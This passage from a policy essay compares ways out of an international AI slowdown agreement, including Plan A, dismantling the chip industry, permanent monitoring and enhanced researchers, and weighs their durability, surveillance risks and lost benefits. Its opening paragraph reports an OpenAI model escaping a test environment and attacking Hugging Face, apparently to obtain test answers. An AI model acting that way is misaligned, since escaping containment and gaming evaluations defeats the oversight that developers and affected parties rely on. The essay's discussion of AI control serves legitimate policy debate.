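Present methods of control are not good enough even for that. By July 2026 an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The incident is poor evidence about what governments could achieve with years of preparation, but it shows how much control methods would have to improve. Kokotajlo himself thinks people could probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A very well, but he expects that in reality they won't solve it in time. Soares sees some value in trying anyway, because the attempt could produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development completely.

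### Removing the means

Governments could instead try to make AGI much harder to build. The commenter who wanted to destroy AI hardware proposed getting rid of a large share of existing chips, the factories that make them, ASML's most advanced machines and the equipment used to build those machines. Governments would also disperse the engineering teams so that their skills were lost. The commenter estimated that if the agreement then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again. Scher and colleagues also think rebuilding could take a decade or more, but they left this measure out of their agreement because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

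A long rebuilding time gives governments a chance to repair a broken agreement. Suppose an agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year. If every collapse is final, it has an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty years. If governments manage to restore it after four out of five collapses, before anyone has finished rebuilding, the rate of final failure drops to 1 percent a year and the chance of lasting fifty years rises to 61 percent.

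Destroying the chip industry works only if nobody has kept enough chips. One of the scenario's creators called the idea plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would be tiny compared with everyone else's under Plan A, but it might be by far the most advanced in a world that had destroyed its chip industry. After a decade or so, it could have made algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient. The commenter replied that most chips break after about five years of use and that the project would struggle to replace them.

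The commenter hoped that the delay would give the world time to become more peaceful, so that in 2126 the United States and China might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. Europe's progress since 1926 is a fair reason for hope, although the Second World War happened during that period.

A milder version would stop the construction of new data centres and let research continue. A contributor to the AI Futures Project discussion guessed that heavy restrictions on chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. In the forecast described earlier, a freeze in 2027 gained only nine years, and a later one much less. Kokotajlo finds the approach reasonable, because countries that abandoned the deal would still have to build their data centres before they could race at full speed. He prefers Plan A, partly because people can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data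 centre.

Permanent monitoring would not require anyone to give up the technology. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines this possibility for technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. If small groups could use such a technology, Bostrom argued, the world might survive only with effective global government and policing good enough to stop nearly anyone who tried to use it. He imagined each person wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while computers looked for suspicious behaviour and alerted human officers. He wrote that certain inventions might make such monitoring necessary, and recognised that it could enable tyranny.

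An AI agreement with no exit could gradually lead to that world. As long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on data centres. If better algorithms made ordinary computers dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor homes and offices. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable, which is one of their reasons for restricting research.

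### Tyranny and lost benefits

Even a temporary agreement would give governments a great deal of power. Under Plan A, officials could read most of what passes through AI systems, at a time when businesses, engineers and politicians would be using AI for almost everything. The critic of the AI Futures Project calculates from its documents that only 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a millionth of the total, could come with a promise from AI companies not to keep users' data. Another 100 million would have a partial guarantee, and 100 billion would have none.

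One of Plan A's creators answered that the plan would still work with much more privacy, and that surveillance would probably be worse if a few companies or governments raced to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that, without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. These replies are persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is many decades away would be accepting surveillance for little benefit. Mowshowitz agrees that such a person should oppose Plan A.

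The replies also compare the plan as written with its alternatives, but governments might not carry it out as written. Another participant in the discussion argued that for every plan that protects the public, there is a similar one that gives the people in charge more power, and that they would choose that one. Plan A tries to prevent this by spreading AI among many companies and countries. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, gives about a 70 percent chance that this would produce many roughly equal AI systems. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a government worried enough to make the deal would be more likely to take over the AI companies.

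In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) objected to an indefinite pause. He thought that enforcing one worldwide would require something close to a world government, with a serious risk of tyranny. He also thought that the pause would deprive people of faster economic growth and medical progress, and he warned that a pause meant to be short could become indefinite.

A rough calculation shows when a delay's lost benefits would outweigh its added safety. About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion. If AGI could prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.75 percent chance of human extinction. A ten-year delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points, and a fifty-year delay if it lowered the risk by more than 37.5. If AGI could prevent only a third of the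 deaths, these thresholds would fall by two-thirds. They would also be far lower for anyone who counted the future generations that extinction would prevent. On these assumptions, Barnett's objection is strong against an indefinite pause and fairly weak against a decade's delay, at least for people who think the risk is high.

Plan A's supporters add that their slowdown would bring most of the benefits early. Kokotajlo thinks that even with no further progress, existing AI would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035 under Plan A. Both assume that AI is already close to transforming the economy, so their forecasts are less reassuring to a patient who expects slower progress.

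### How long restraint would have to last

The exits differ in how much time they need and in what would happen if the agreement collapsed first.

| Exit | Time needed | What countries could do after a collapse | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research by people | Possibly decades | Use all their existing chips and models | People can learn to align systems stronger than any they are allowed to build |
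| Enhanced researchers | About 45 years or more | The same, with abler researchers | Enhancement works, and enhanced people are careful |
| Handover to AI under Plan A | About 11 years | Race faster than before, unless they destroy the new chips | Closely watched AI can help make its successors trustworthy |
| Dismantled chip industry | No fixed end | Rebuild in 10 to 20 years | Nobody can build AGI with hidden or ordinary chips |
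| Permanent monitoring | Never ends | Start building at once | Inspectors remain competent and honest, and governments keep admitting them |

Published guesses about how long restraint could hold are hard to compare because they measure different things. The six months and couple of years that Scher and colleagues give for narrow agreements are based on how far behind other developers are. The 10 to 20 years after dismantling is based on how long it takes to rebuild an industry, and the 15 to 30 years for restricting chips on how fast research would continue without them. These last two are commenters' guesses, with no calculation behind them. None of the four figures measures how long governments would want to keep an agreement.

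Alexander's limit of a decade or two addresses that, but it rests mostly on a few arms agreements that ended. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years, so he may be too pessimistic. But that treaty lets the strongest countries keep their weapons, and the agreements that most tightly limited the United States and Russia or the Soviet Union lasted 15 to 31 years.

The best exit depends heavily on the yearly chance of failure. The table compares Plan A's 11 years with the 45 years that enhancement might take, assuming the chance stays constant.

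| Yearly chance that the agreement fails | Chance of lasting 11 years | Chance of lasting 45 years | How many times as likely to work the slower exit must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 64% | 1.4 |
| 3% | 72% | 25% | 2.8 |
| 5% | 57% | 10% | 5.7 |

At 1 percent, someone who gives Plan A's handover a 50 percent chance of working should prefer to wait for enhanced researchers if those researchers have a better than 70 percent chance of succeeding. At 3 percent, a 45-year wait would not be justified even if success were certain. This comparison slightly understates the case for waiting, because an agreement that failed after thirty years would still have given researchers thirty years to work.

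Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would see a strong argument for something much closer to a complete shutdown if he became convinced that countries could make stable deals lasting decades. Soares, who already prefers a shutdown, disagrees with him mainly about whether monitored AI systems can produce the right answers.
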